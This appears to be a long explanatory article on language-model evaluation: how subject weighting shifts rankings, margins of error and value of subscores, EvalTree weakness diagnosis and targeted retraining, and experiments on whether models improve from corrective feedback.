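In these percentages, a change from usually fifth under one mix to usually sixth under another can count as a significant difference, just like a fall from first to last. The percentages therefore do not mean that half of all pairs of models changed places. With 100 draws per mix, the test can detect quite small shifts, and more draws would probably have produced more significant results.

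In English, Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest average score under three of the mixes, but under the Chatbot Arena mix it scored 72.7 per cent and Qwen3-30B scored 74.4. Qwen3-30B was almost ten points better at technology, while Qwen3-Next-80B was better at humanities, culture and the arts, which probably explains the reversal. In Korean, Qwen3-Next-80B came first under all four mixes. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model had the lowest English score in each of the six broad subjects, so it came last under every mix.

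Qwen3-30B and Llama-3-70B, two real models from the same experiment, differ in the same way as A and B, but by less. Qwen3-30B scored 85.8 per cent in biology and 63.8 in law, while Llama-3-70B scored 82.6 and 67.7. On a test that was 80 per cent biology and 20 per cent law, Qwen3-30B would score higher, by 81.4 to 79.6. If those proportions were reversed, Llama-3-70B would score higher, by 70.7 to 68.2.

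Some benchmarks are more sensitive to the mix of subjects than others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks, then removed some items from overrepresented subdomains. Average scores shifted substantially on the benchmarks where performance was uneven and stayed fairly stable on the others.

### Settling the mix in advance

Schools deal with this problem by drawing up a test blueprint before anyone writes the questions. The blueprint is a table that sets how many questions or marks each topic will get, usually based on the syllabus, and it often divides each topic by the kind of thinking required. The blueprint for Maya's fractions quiz would have four questions on each of its three topics. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes an American exam for prospective primary teachers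 with 30 questions each on language arts, mathematics, social studies and science. People may disagree with such weights, but examiners can't adjust them afterwards to favour a particular candidate.

A general-purpose model has no syllabus, so the weight of each subject has to come from the model's intended use. BenchHub lets users set these weights and gives five examples. The example for a Korean counselling service gives psychology a weight of 0.5, social intelligence 0.3 and everyday topics such as family and work 0.2. The example for a legal chatbot gives equal weight to law questions, reasoning questions and questions with open-ended answers, and Qwen3-30B came first. On law questions alone, Llama-3-70B was the best of the 15 models, and Qwen3-30B was about four points behind. A law firm that cares most about legal knowledge could reasonably choose other weights and another model.

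*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* acknowledges that people could also choose a mix of subjects that makes a favoured model win, and asks users to document their criteria. Declaring the weights before testing would be a stronger safeguard. If developers also publish the score for each subject, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### How many questions a subfield needs

Many benchmarks already report scores for parts of the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counts 363 that do and 91 that do not. But each of these scores rests on fewer questions than the total, so chance affects it more. If the questions are like a random sample of all possible questions on the topic, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

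margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For a model with an accuracy of 70 per cent, this gives:

| Questions | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points | 42 to 98% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 61 to 79% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 67 to 73% |

A benchmark of 1,000 questions therefore has a margin of error of 3 points overall. The margin for each subject is 9 points if the benchmark is divided equally into ten subjects, and 28 points if it is divided into a hundred. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions. To show that a model is weaker in one subject than another, testers need to allow for error in both scores. With 100 questions in each subject and accuracies around 70 per cent, the margin on the difference is about 13 points.

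The formula is unreliable for very small samples. If a model gets none of three questions right, it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. A better method is to work out which true accuracies could produce that result. A model with a true accuracy of p gets all three questions wrong with probability (1 − p)³, which is one in eight if p is 50 per cent and still about one in 20 if p is 63 per cent. A model that scores 0 per cent on three questions could therefore have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

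Long lists of subfields will contain many such accidents. A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent in each of 300 subfields, tested on three questions in each, would score zero in about eight of them by chance. A developer who collected training data for those eight would be wasting effort. EvalTree, a later method for finding weaknesses, uses significance tests to guard against this.

Perfect scores need the same caution. In the BenchHub results, one model scored 100 per cent in sculpture, but there were probably only 14 questions, because every score in that subject is a multiple of 1/14. A model with a true accuracy of 81 per cent would get all 14 right about one time in 20.

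*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language education, runs each of its 1,000 tasks three times. Differences between tasks account for 85 to 92 per cent of the variance behind the overall score's margin of error, so adding new tasks would improve precision far more than repeating the existing ones. The benchmark also tests whether a model's scores on 12 competencies differ by more than chance would produce.

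### When a subscore adds information

Educational researchers call the score on one part of a test a subscore. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, argue that a subscore should be reported only if it is reliable enough that users are not reacting to noise and contains information that the rest of the test does not. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines that cover both conditions. A pupil's true subscore is the average the pupil would get over many equivalent tests of the same topic. Testers can estimate it from the observed subscore or from the total score. By Haberman's rule, the observed subscore adds value only if it gives the more accurate estimate, measured by average squared error across everyone who takes the test.

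Sinharay and colleagues apply the rule to Mary, an imaginary candidate in the exam for primary teachers. She scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 out of 120 overall, where the average is 78.6.

- From the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1
- From the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The 0.85 is the subscore's reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests. Multiplying by it moves Mary's estimate towards the average, because an unusually low score is probably due in part to bad luck. The 0.31 reflects how closely the total is related to mathematics.

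The two estimates are five marks apart. The table below shows each method's accuracy across all candidates, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect.

| Subject | From the subscore | From the total | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

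Only the mathematics subscore passes. In science, the total predicts a candidate's true subscore better than the 30 science questions do, even though three quarters of the total comes from other subjects. The best estimates combine both scores, and for Mary they give 14.4. A school can therefore report results by subject if it uses the total to make them more reliable.

Shorter subtests are less reliable. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On the first test, 6,035 candidates scored in about the bottom quarter in science. Of these, 34 per cent scored above that level on the second test and 49 per cent did on the third. Extra science lessons based on the first test would have gone to many people who did not need them.

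In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) concludes that subscores must meet strict standards. In the paper's survey of 25 tests in actual use, 16 had no subscore that passed Haberman's rule. A subscore generally needed about 20 questions, and its correlation with the other subscores, corrected for measurement error, had to be below about 0.85.

### Are a model's subject scores distinct?

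The first condition is easier to meet for a model than for a person. Nobody could give Mary another thousand mathematics questions, while developers can give a model as many as they can find or write. But more questions won't make two abilities distinct, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others.

Researchers study this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) also found high correlations between MMLU subjects,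 and proposes using results in related subjects to improve the estimate for each one, much as the total improved the estimate for Mary.

Some of this correlation comes from comparing models of very different sizes. If a school gave the same tests to children aged five to eighteen, scores in every subject would correlate, because older children do better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

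In Kearns's basic analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. The preferred analysis, which adjusted for model size and for the way scores level off near their minimum and maximum, produced two large factors that accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns says the dominant factor disappeared because size was treated separately. But an analysis that adjusted only for the levelling off gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so that adjustment probably made most of the difference. The number of abilities researchers find evidently depends a good deal on their statistical assumptions.

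*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Matteson, 2026) provides the most direct test of subject scores. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of very hard academic questions in eight subject categories. Using 29 models' answers to its text-only multiple-choice questions, Matteson found no evidence that the subjects measure distinct abilities. A simulation showed that 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct abilities, but not to rule out small differences. However, rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than a single ability would predict.

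These findings are compatible with BenchHub's. Across a wide range of models, overall ability explains most of the differences in scores in every subject, which is why the weakest model came last under every mix. A small difference in one subject can decide which of two similarly strong models comes first.

Subjects may also be the wrong way to divide a test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 72 models' answers to 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They found four main factors, which seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation, recall and applied judgment. Physics questions differed widely in which factors they depended on, as did psychology questions. This suggests that a low physics score could come from trouble with long calculations in any subject. The interpretation is tentative because GPT-5 proposed the factors'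 names, which the researchers then revised.

Haberman's rule also assumes a population of test takers, whereas a developer usually wants to compare successive versions of one model. If new training data improved only the model's performance on law questions, its total score across fifty subjects would barely change. The law score could then be worth tracking even if it added no information beyond the total when comparing hundreds of different models.

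### The case for publishing results item by item

Reweighting subjects, computing margins for them and applying Haberman's rule all require results for individual items, or at least summaries of those results that are more detailed than a single average. Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely publish this data, and have assembled OpenEval, a repository of more than 8 million responses to about 225,000 items.

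Item-level data can also show that a test measures something unintended. One set of 1,000 questions tests simple deduction, with puzzles such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" When Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers (mouse, wolf, and sheep or cat). The scores therefore partly reflected the models' tendency to name particular animals. Jiang and colleagues also found MMLU questions that weaker models answered correctly more often than the models that did best on the rest of the test. Such questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

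Faulty or uninformative questions are especially damaging to subfield scores, which are based on few questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 46 of MMLU's 100 abstract algebra questions and 39 of its 135 anatomy questions do not help separate strong models from weak ones. A score based on 100 questions may therefore contain much less information about differences between models than the number of questions suggests.

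The main objection to publication is the risk of contamination, and some researchers would rather encrypt test questions or restrict access to them. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours those who already have access, and that open data helps outsiders detect contamination. This doesn't help a developer who needs a test no model has seen. A compromise would be to publish each item's subject and every model's result on it but keep the wording private. Outsiders could then change the mix of subjects and calculate the margins, but could not read a suspicious question to find out what was wrong with it.

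## EvalTree: using test results to choose what a model is trained on next

A developer can use a model's results on each item to decide what to teach it next. In a full formative cycle, the developer tests the model, diagnoses its weaknesses, trains it on material that addresses them, and tests it again. LLMMaps recommended such a cycle but did not try it. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) carried out all four steps.

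EvalTree produces a weakness profile, which is a written list of the abilities on which a model scores poorly. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 per cent of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1 per cent of questions on analysing geometric figures with trigonometry. A developer could respond by adding trigonometric geometry to the training data. This is formative use in the curriculum sense, because the profile informs the developer's choice of training data and is never given to the model.

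### Building the tree

EvalTree groups test items by the ability they need, instead of fitting them into an existing list of subjects as LLMMaps does.

1. **Describe.** A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the skill required, without the details of the question.
2. **Embed.** A second model converts each phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can treat them as points in space and measure the distances between them.
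3. **Cluster.** A standard algorithm, K-means, divides the points into groups around central points. EvalTree tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the division in which points lie closest to their own group and farthest from the others. It then divides each group in the same way, until no further division separates the points well.
4. **Summarise.** A language model writes a phrase covering the skills in each of the smallest groups, then a phrase covering those phrases, and so on up to the whole benchmark.

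In Maya's quiz, the description for 1/2 + 1/3 might be "adding fractions with different denominators". The four addition questions would probably form one group, inside a larger group for calculating with fractions.

Building the tree does not require answers from the model under test, so developers can use the same tree for many models. They only need to compute each model's accuracy in every group. But the summaries are not always informative. One group in the experiments was called "Solving and manipulating algebraic, quadratic, and probability equations", which is too broad to identify a single ability.

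### Deciding what counts as a weakness

Many of the groups are small, so a low score may be bad luck. EvalTree guards against this with a binomial test. The user sets a threshold accuracy, τ, and the test asks how likely a model with a true accuracy of τ would be to get so few questions right. For k right answers out of n, the probability is

p = Σ C(n, i) × τⁱ × (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

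where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. If p is below 0.05, the score is significantly low.

Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent. A model that gets 16 of 40 questions right has a p of about 0.01, so its score is significantly low. A model that gets 4 of 10 right has the same accuracy, but its p is about 0.17, which means that a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would do that badly about one time in six.

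The program starts with the whole benchmark and works down the tree. It lists a group as a weakness if the group and all its direct subgroups with at least 20 items have significantly low scores. Suppose a model gets 38 of 80 fraction questions right, with 12 of 40 on addition and 26 of 40 on multiplication. The total is significantly below 60 per cent, but the multiplication score is not, so the program skips "fractions" and lists only addition. Once it lists a group, it doesn't search inside it, so no item counts towards two weaknesses.

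Because a tree involves many tests, some groups will still look significantly weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this, so users have to allow for it when they choose the threshold.

### Do the profiles find real weaknesses?

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff uses GPT-4o to suggest 20 possible weaknesses from 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right. QualEval uses a language model to write one list of 20 abilities for the whole benchmark, then assigns each item to two of them. Both methods keep the abilities with the lowest scores.

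Models scored lower on the abilities that EvalTree identified as weak than on those the other methods identified, when tested on questions that weren't used in the diagnosis. But this comparison can't show whether a method missed anything, because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. The researchers therefore invented test results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. In one version, it had a 70 per cent chance of answering an ordinary question correctly and a 14 per cent chance for a question that involved one of its weaknesses.

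| Method | Questions covered by the profile that involved a real weakness | Questions involving a real weakness that the profile covered |
|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% |
| QualEval | 35% | nearly 100% |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% |

TextDiff and QualEval missed little because their descriptions were broad. One of the planted weaknesses was using Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while QualEval listed solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. EvalTree's description would help a teacher much more.

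Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, ran EvalTree on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 1,500 items from each of four benchmarks to diagnose weaknesses and another 1,500 from each to check the diagnosis. In 18 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the model also scored below its own average on new items from the areas EvalTree had identified as weak, though the gap was under three points in half of those 18. They also report that EvalTree's ranking of weaknesses often changed on the new items. This criticism is less convincing, because EvalTree does not rank weaknesses, and they treated the order in which it lists them as a ranking by severity.

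### Retraining on the weaknesses

To test whether a profile helps improve a model, Zeng and colleagues retrained two small models, one on mathematics and one on DS-1000, a benchmark of Python data science problems.

| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B |
| Questions for diagnosis | 4,000 | 600 |
| Questions for the final test | 1,000 | 400 |
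| Weaknesses found | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy before retraining | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 52.4% | 36.9% |

GPT-4o mini wrote the new training questions and then answered them. For each question, a program picked one of the weaknesses at random and gave GPT-4o mini a description of that weakness and five of the diagnosis questions as examples. The researchers trained the model on 128 of the resulting question-and-answer pairs.

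Other copies of the starting models received the same amount of training material, based on weaknesses identified by TextDiff, weaknesses identified by QualEval, or a generic description such as general mathematical reasoning. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds and averaged the results. The EvalTree copies improved most on both benchmarks. On MATH they gained 3.7 percentage points, 2.5 times as much as the copies trained on generic material, which must have gained about 1.5 points.

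The results also depend on how the tree groups the items. With a different clustering algorithm, the retrained model scored slightly higher on MATH, at 52.9 per cent, but only 33.4 per cent on DS-1000, losing almost half of the gain there.

This is good evidence that a diagnosis can make a small amount of training data more useful. All the copies learned from material modelled on real benchmark questions, so familiarity with the format does not explain EvalTree's lead over the generic material. But the final test came from the same benchmark as the diagnosis. A higher score therefore does not show better mathematics in general, just as a class that practises on past papers may improve only on that kind of test. The published accuracies also cover the whole test, so they do not show whether the improvement came from the nine weak areas. Both models were small and learned from data written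 by another model, so the result may not apply to the largest models or to data written by people.

### Does the improvement carry over to other tests?

An experiment that showed broader improvement would need

- final tests from different sources than the diagnosis,
- a comparison group trained on equally good, untargeted material in the same subject,
- the original model's score on every final test, to reveal both gains and losses, and
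- several training runs for each kind of material.

The result would be more general if the experiment used larger models and data written by people. Later experiments meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to list the skills missing from a small model's answers to MATH questions, then to write new questions that needed those skills. Retraining on this material raised Llama 3.2 3B's average score on MATH and other mathematics benchmarks from 30.5 to 37.2 per cent. An equal amount of new material based on questions similar to those that were difficult for the model raised it only to 33.0. Qwen2.5 3B's average rose from 39.4 to 44.6 per cent with the skill-based material and to 41.6 with the alternative. The benefit therefore extended beyond the benchmark used for diagnosis, but the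 tests covered only mathematics.

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) included EvalTree in a harder test, reported in *CRAFT*. They diagnosed four small models from long answers to finance and law questions, then trained copies of each on about 1,000 examples. They then tested the copies on 13 other benchmarks in the two fields, which mostly required short answers such as a choice, a label or a number. In the table, "Random" means training material from the same field without any diagnosis, and "CRAFT" is the researchers' own method.

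| Model | Field | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

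EvalTree beat random material in five of the eight comparisons, and its average advantage across all eight was only 0.7 points. Its large advantage on MATH did not carry over to these tests. CRAFT beat random material in all eight, by an average of 3.1 points.

The main difference between the two methods is that EvalTree groups whole questions, while CRAFT groups the separate criteria in each question's rubric. The finance questions had about 17 criteria each. If an answer applies the right formula to the wrong line of a company's accounts, marks for each criterion show which part went wrong, which a single mark for the question would not.

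The researchers measured how much each trained model's score varied when the model answered the questions again, but not how much another training run would have changed it. They also give no scores for the original models, so the results show that targeted material worked better on average than untargeted material, but not whether either improved the models. In some cases, targeted material did worse. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7 per cent after CRAFT's training and 21.8 per cent after training on random material.

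*IndustryLLM* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in industrial procurement. A model trained on 25,000 question-and-answer pairs targeting its weaknesses did better on 5,000 held-out questions than a copy trained on 25,000 pairs drawn from all topics. But one language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the questions, supplied the training answers and scored the answers used for diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence about performance on tests from other sources.

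### Teacher models and student models

EvalTree diagnoses a model once, whereas in other systems a "teacher" model chooses a "student" model's training data over several rounds and receives the student's results after each. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) used GPT-4o as the teacher. The teacher received a list of the student's errors, wrote training examples, and received a new list after the student had trained on them. In a control condition, the teacher received randomly chosen training questions instead of the student's errors.

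| Student's task | Before teaching | Teacher did not see errors | Teacher saw errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (GQA) | 44.2% | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 15.8% | 19.8% | 23.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 16.5% | 16.5% | 18.9% |

Showing the teacher the errors helped the student on all three tasks, though on MATH the student made about half of that gain without the teacher seeing them. When the researchers first sorted the errors by skill, which is closer to what EvalTree does, the average gain fell from 4.6 points to 3.2, and on MATH the student did no better than when the teacher saw no errors. Sorting errors by skill makes them easier for people to understand, but a capable teacher model may do better with the raw list.

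The teacher's ability mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o as the teacher and worked from the unsorted errors, the student's gain on MATH disappeared. This suggests that part of the benefit in such experiments comes from training on a stronger model's output. EvalTree's training data also came from another model, and developers of the most capable models may have no stronger teacher to use.

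Students in DataEnvGym improved most on mathematics topics of medium difficulty. Khan and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the idea that people learn best from problems slightly too hard to solve alone. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the teacher may have written too few good questions on the hardest topics.

Diagnoses seem to be specific to each model. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that operate computers. Its training data worked best when the teacher had a report on the weaknesses of the student being trained. Without such a report, generating data over several rounds was no better than generating it all at once.

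Agents can now run the entire cycle. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), Yu, Yin and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 ten hours and one graphics processor to improve each of four small models on each of seven benchmarks. After each round, the agent tested the model, read a sample of its answers, and classified the main failures as problems with the data, the training or the way it posed the questions. It raised the average score from 7.5 to 26.9, while an agent without the structured procedure reached 23.2. The versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1, though the developers had no ten-hour limit.

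### When more training data is the wrong remedy

Knowing where a model fails doesn't explain why it fails. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible causes of a gap in knowledge. The model may lack a fact, have it but fail to recall it reliably, or recall it but be unable to apply it. The training needed is, respectively, exposure to the fact, practice in recalling it, or examples of its use. Choosing the training by the estimated cause led to scores 5.17 points higher than choosing it only by the location of the weakness. The cause can also change while the failure remains. In 57.1 per cent of the cases where a model still could not apply some knowledge after a round of training, its ability to recognise or recall that knowledge had changed.

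Bennett's point about teachers' inferences applies here too, because a low score does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model at the Chinese company Baidu whose score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.1 per cent after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a setting had stopped it from learning when to end its text, so the fall could be mistaken for worse reasoning. Correcting the setting, with no change to the data, raised the score to 66.4 per cent, higher than before the extra training.

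A model can also rank low because of a fault in the test. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to public votes in Chatbot Arena and looked for groups of questions on which strong models ranked unexpectedly low. In a group about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. An automatic filter marked 19.5 per cent of the requests in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7 per cent across the whole benchmark. The stronger models tended to refuse such requests, and voters preferred the models that complied. When the filter marked only one of the two answers as toxic, voters chose that answer 87 per cent of the time in this group, compared with 51 per cent overall.

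The 87 per cent may be based on as few as 38 votes, and some voters may have had good reason to object to a refusal. But a developer who treated the low ranking as a weakness and trained GPT-4 to win more of these votes would probably have made it more willing to write abusive text.

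## Whether a model improves when told what it got wrong: the Feedback Friction experiments

Developers can use EvalTree's profiles to decide what to teach a model next. Formative assessment also gives pupils feedback they can use themselves. To test this with a model, researchers give it feedback and let it try again.

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models improve when told what they got wrong, under better conditions than most pupils get. The teacher always had the answer key, and the learner got up to ten rounds of feedback. The models improved, often by a lot, but usually stopped well short of the score that the feedback made possible.

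### How the experiment worked

The learners, which the researchers call solvers, were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking (in which the model reasons at length before answering). GPT-4.1 mini acted as the teacher.

1. The solver answers a question, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini receives the correct answer, all the solver's earlier attempts and, where one exists, a worked solution. It writes a comment on what went wrong.
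3. A filter hides the final answer if the comment gives it away.
4. The solver receives the question again, with its earlier attempts and the comments on them, and makes another attempt.

Once a solver gets a question right, that question counts as solved, so its accuracy can only rise from round to round.

The experiments used nine tasks. Two were sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two were trivia quizzes (TriviaQA and PopQA), and three were multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions). The other two tasks were multiplying five-digit numbers, one in decimal and one in hexadecimal (base 16).

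Jiang and colleagues compared each solver with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. The ceiling was below 100 per cent where the feedback was bad. On one contract law question, for example, GPT-4.1 mini kept suggesting that an insurer's duty to pay depended on the homeowner's premiums, which led the solver away from the correct answer.

### How far the models improved

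Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started at about 50 per cent and the other solvers at 20 to 35 per cent. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 points below the ceiling. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this gap is about five to eight problems. On GPQA, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

The solvers used the information in the comments. The table shows how much higher the Llama models' final scores were with GPT-4.1 mini's comments than when they were told only that their answer was wrong.

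| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 points | +13.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 points | +10.6 points |

With the comments, Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME and 96.5 per cent on GPQA. The GPQA score is less impressive than it looks because each question has four options, so a solver that chose a new letter each time would get every question right by the fourth attempt. The models often repeated the same one or two wrong options instead.

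The solvers did worst on the hexadecimal task, where none got more than 20 per cent of the problems right. The feedback showed the intermediate products and hid only the final addition, so they mainly had to add five numbers in base 16.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and would change their view of the problem. The solvers answered yes more than 95 per cent of the time but often repeated the mistake, so a model's yes is apparently even weaker evidence of understanding than a pupil's. One problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the region around the centre was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. After reading the feedback, it stated correctly that the region's boundaries could be slanted, but then described a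 square and answered 1/4 again.

### Why the models got stuck

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the shortfall.

*Feedback Friction* used another model, o4-mini, to classify the questions that the two versions of Claude never solved on four of the tasks. It attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of these failures to the solver not using good feedback, and human checkers agreed with 96 per cent of its classifications. Bad feedback is therefore probably not the main cause. But a solver can also get a wrong answer because it tries to follow a correction and can't do the mathematics, so "resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases.

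In one of the paper's examples, the solver, Llama 4 Scout, answered that wheat was the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and kept that answer when GPT-4.1 mini hinted at another cereal. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat, so the answer key may be wrong.

To keep the solvers from repeating answers, the researchers made their answers more random with each round, which hardly helped. They then had each solver generate 25 answers per round and discarded any it had already given. This raised scores, but not to the ceiling.

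To measure confidence, Jiang and colleagues had solvers answer the same question 50 times after feedback and looked at how much the answers varied. Solvers improved almost not at all on questions where nearly all 50 answers agreed, but went on to correct 40 to 80 per cent of their errors where the answers varied widely. The researchers conclude that confidence predicts resistance to feedback. This comes close to restating the problem, since a solver that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback will probably give it again. Their other measure of confidence, based on the probabilities of the tokens in the first answer, predicted improvement poorly.

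Solvers were not consistently worse at correcting answers about well-known subjects, and Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The three Llama models also failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them got wrong, only two were missed by all three.

A later paper on small models suggests another possible cause. Feedback usually comes with a record of the failed attempt, and language models tend to copy text that is already in front of them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures the combined effect of the record and the feedback as

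G = log P(failed action, before the record) − log P(failed action, after the record)

where P is the probability that the model takes the action. If the record and feedback lower this probability from 0.3 to 0.2, G is positive and the feedback has worked. If they raise it from 0.2 to 0.3, G is negative, and the model has become more likely to repeat the mistake because of the message that was supposed to prevent it. Whether this happens in models as large as Claude 3.7 is a separate question.

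### Newer models, and the effect of just trying again

Some newer models improve a great deal with feedback. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5 wrote programs in ABAP, a language for business software, and received the compiler's error messages. Its success rate rose from 19 to 53 per cent in two rounds, though part of any such rise may come from trying again.

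Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the two effects. They used 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download), each as both student and teacher, and allowed ten attempts per problem. Teachers in the main experiment did not have the answer key. The table shows the average improvement from the first to the tenth attempt, in percentage points.

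| Task | No feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Student models that simply tried again improved roughly half as much as those with the best teacher. The other half of the improvement is evidence that models can use feedback, though choosing the best of 13 teachers for each student after seeing the results exaggerates it slightly. Differences between students explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in improvement, while differences between teachers explained 1 to 12 per cent.

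Feedback from a model that makes mistakes can still help. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 reached 82.8 per cent on a set of olympiad problems with feedback based on the correct answers, and 74.5 per cent with feedback from GPT-5 mini, which solved only 62.5 per cent of the problems by itself. More detailed feedback isn't always better. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 68 per cent of a set of puzzles with the most detailed feedback and one style of prompt, but with another style it did steadily worse as the feedback became more detailed.

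Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to repeating the original experiment, using a teacher that had access to the solution or to test results. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models still left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on dialogues between a teacher and a student, with a reward whenever the student reached the right answer. With feedback, the trained model did nearly as well on a hard mathematics test as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on mathematics also improved its use of feedback in programming and puzzles. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit in programming from training on mathematics, and in mathematics from training on programming.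 Its models also became more likely to ask for information they lacked. The shortfall therefore seems to be at least partly due to training. The leading models have changed since these experiments, so its size may be different today.

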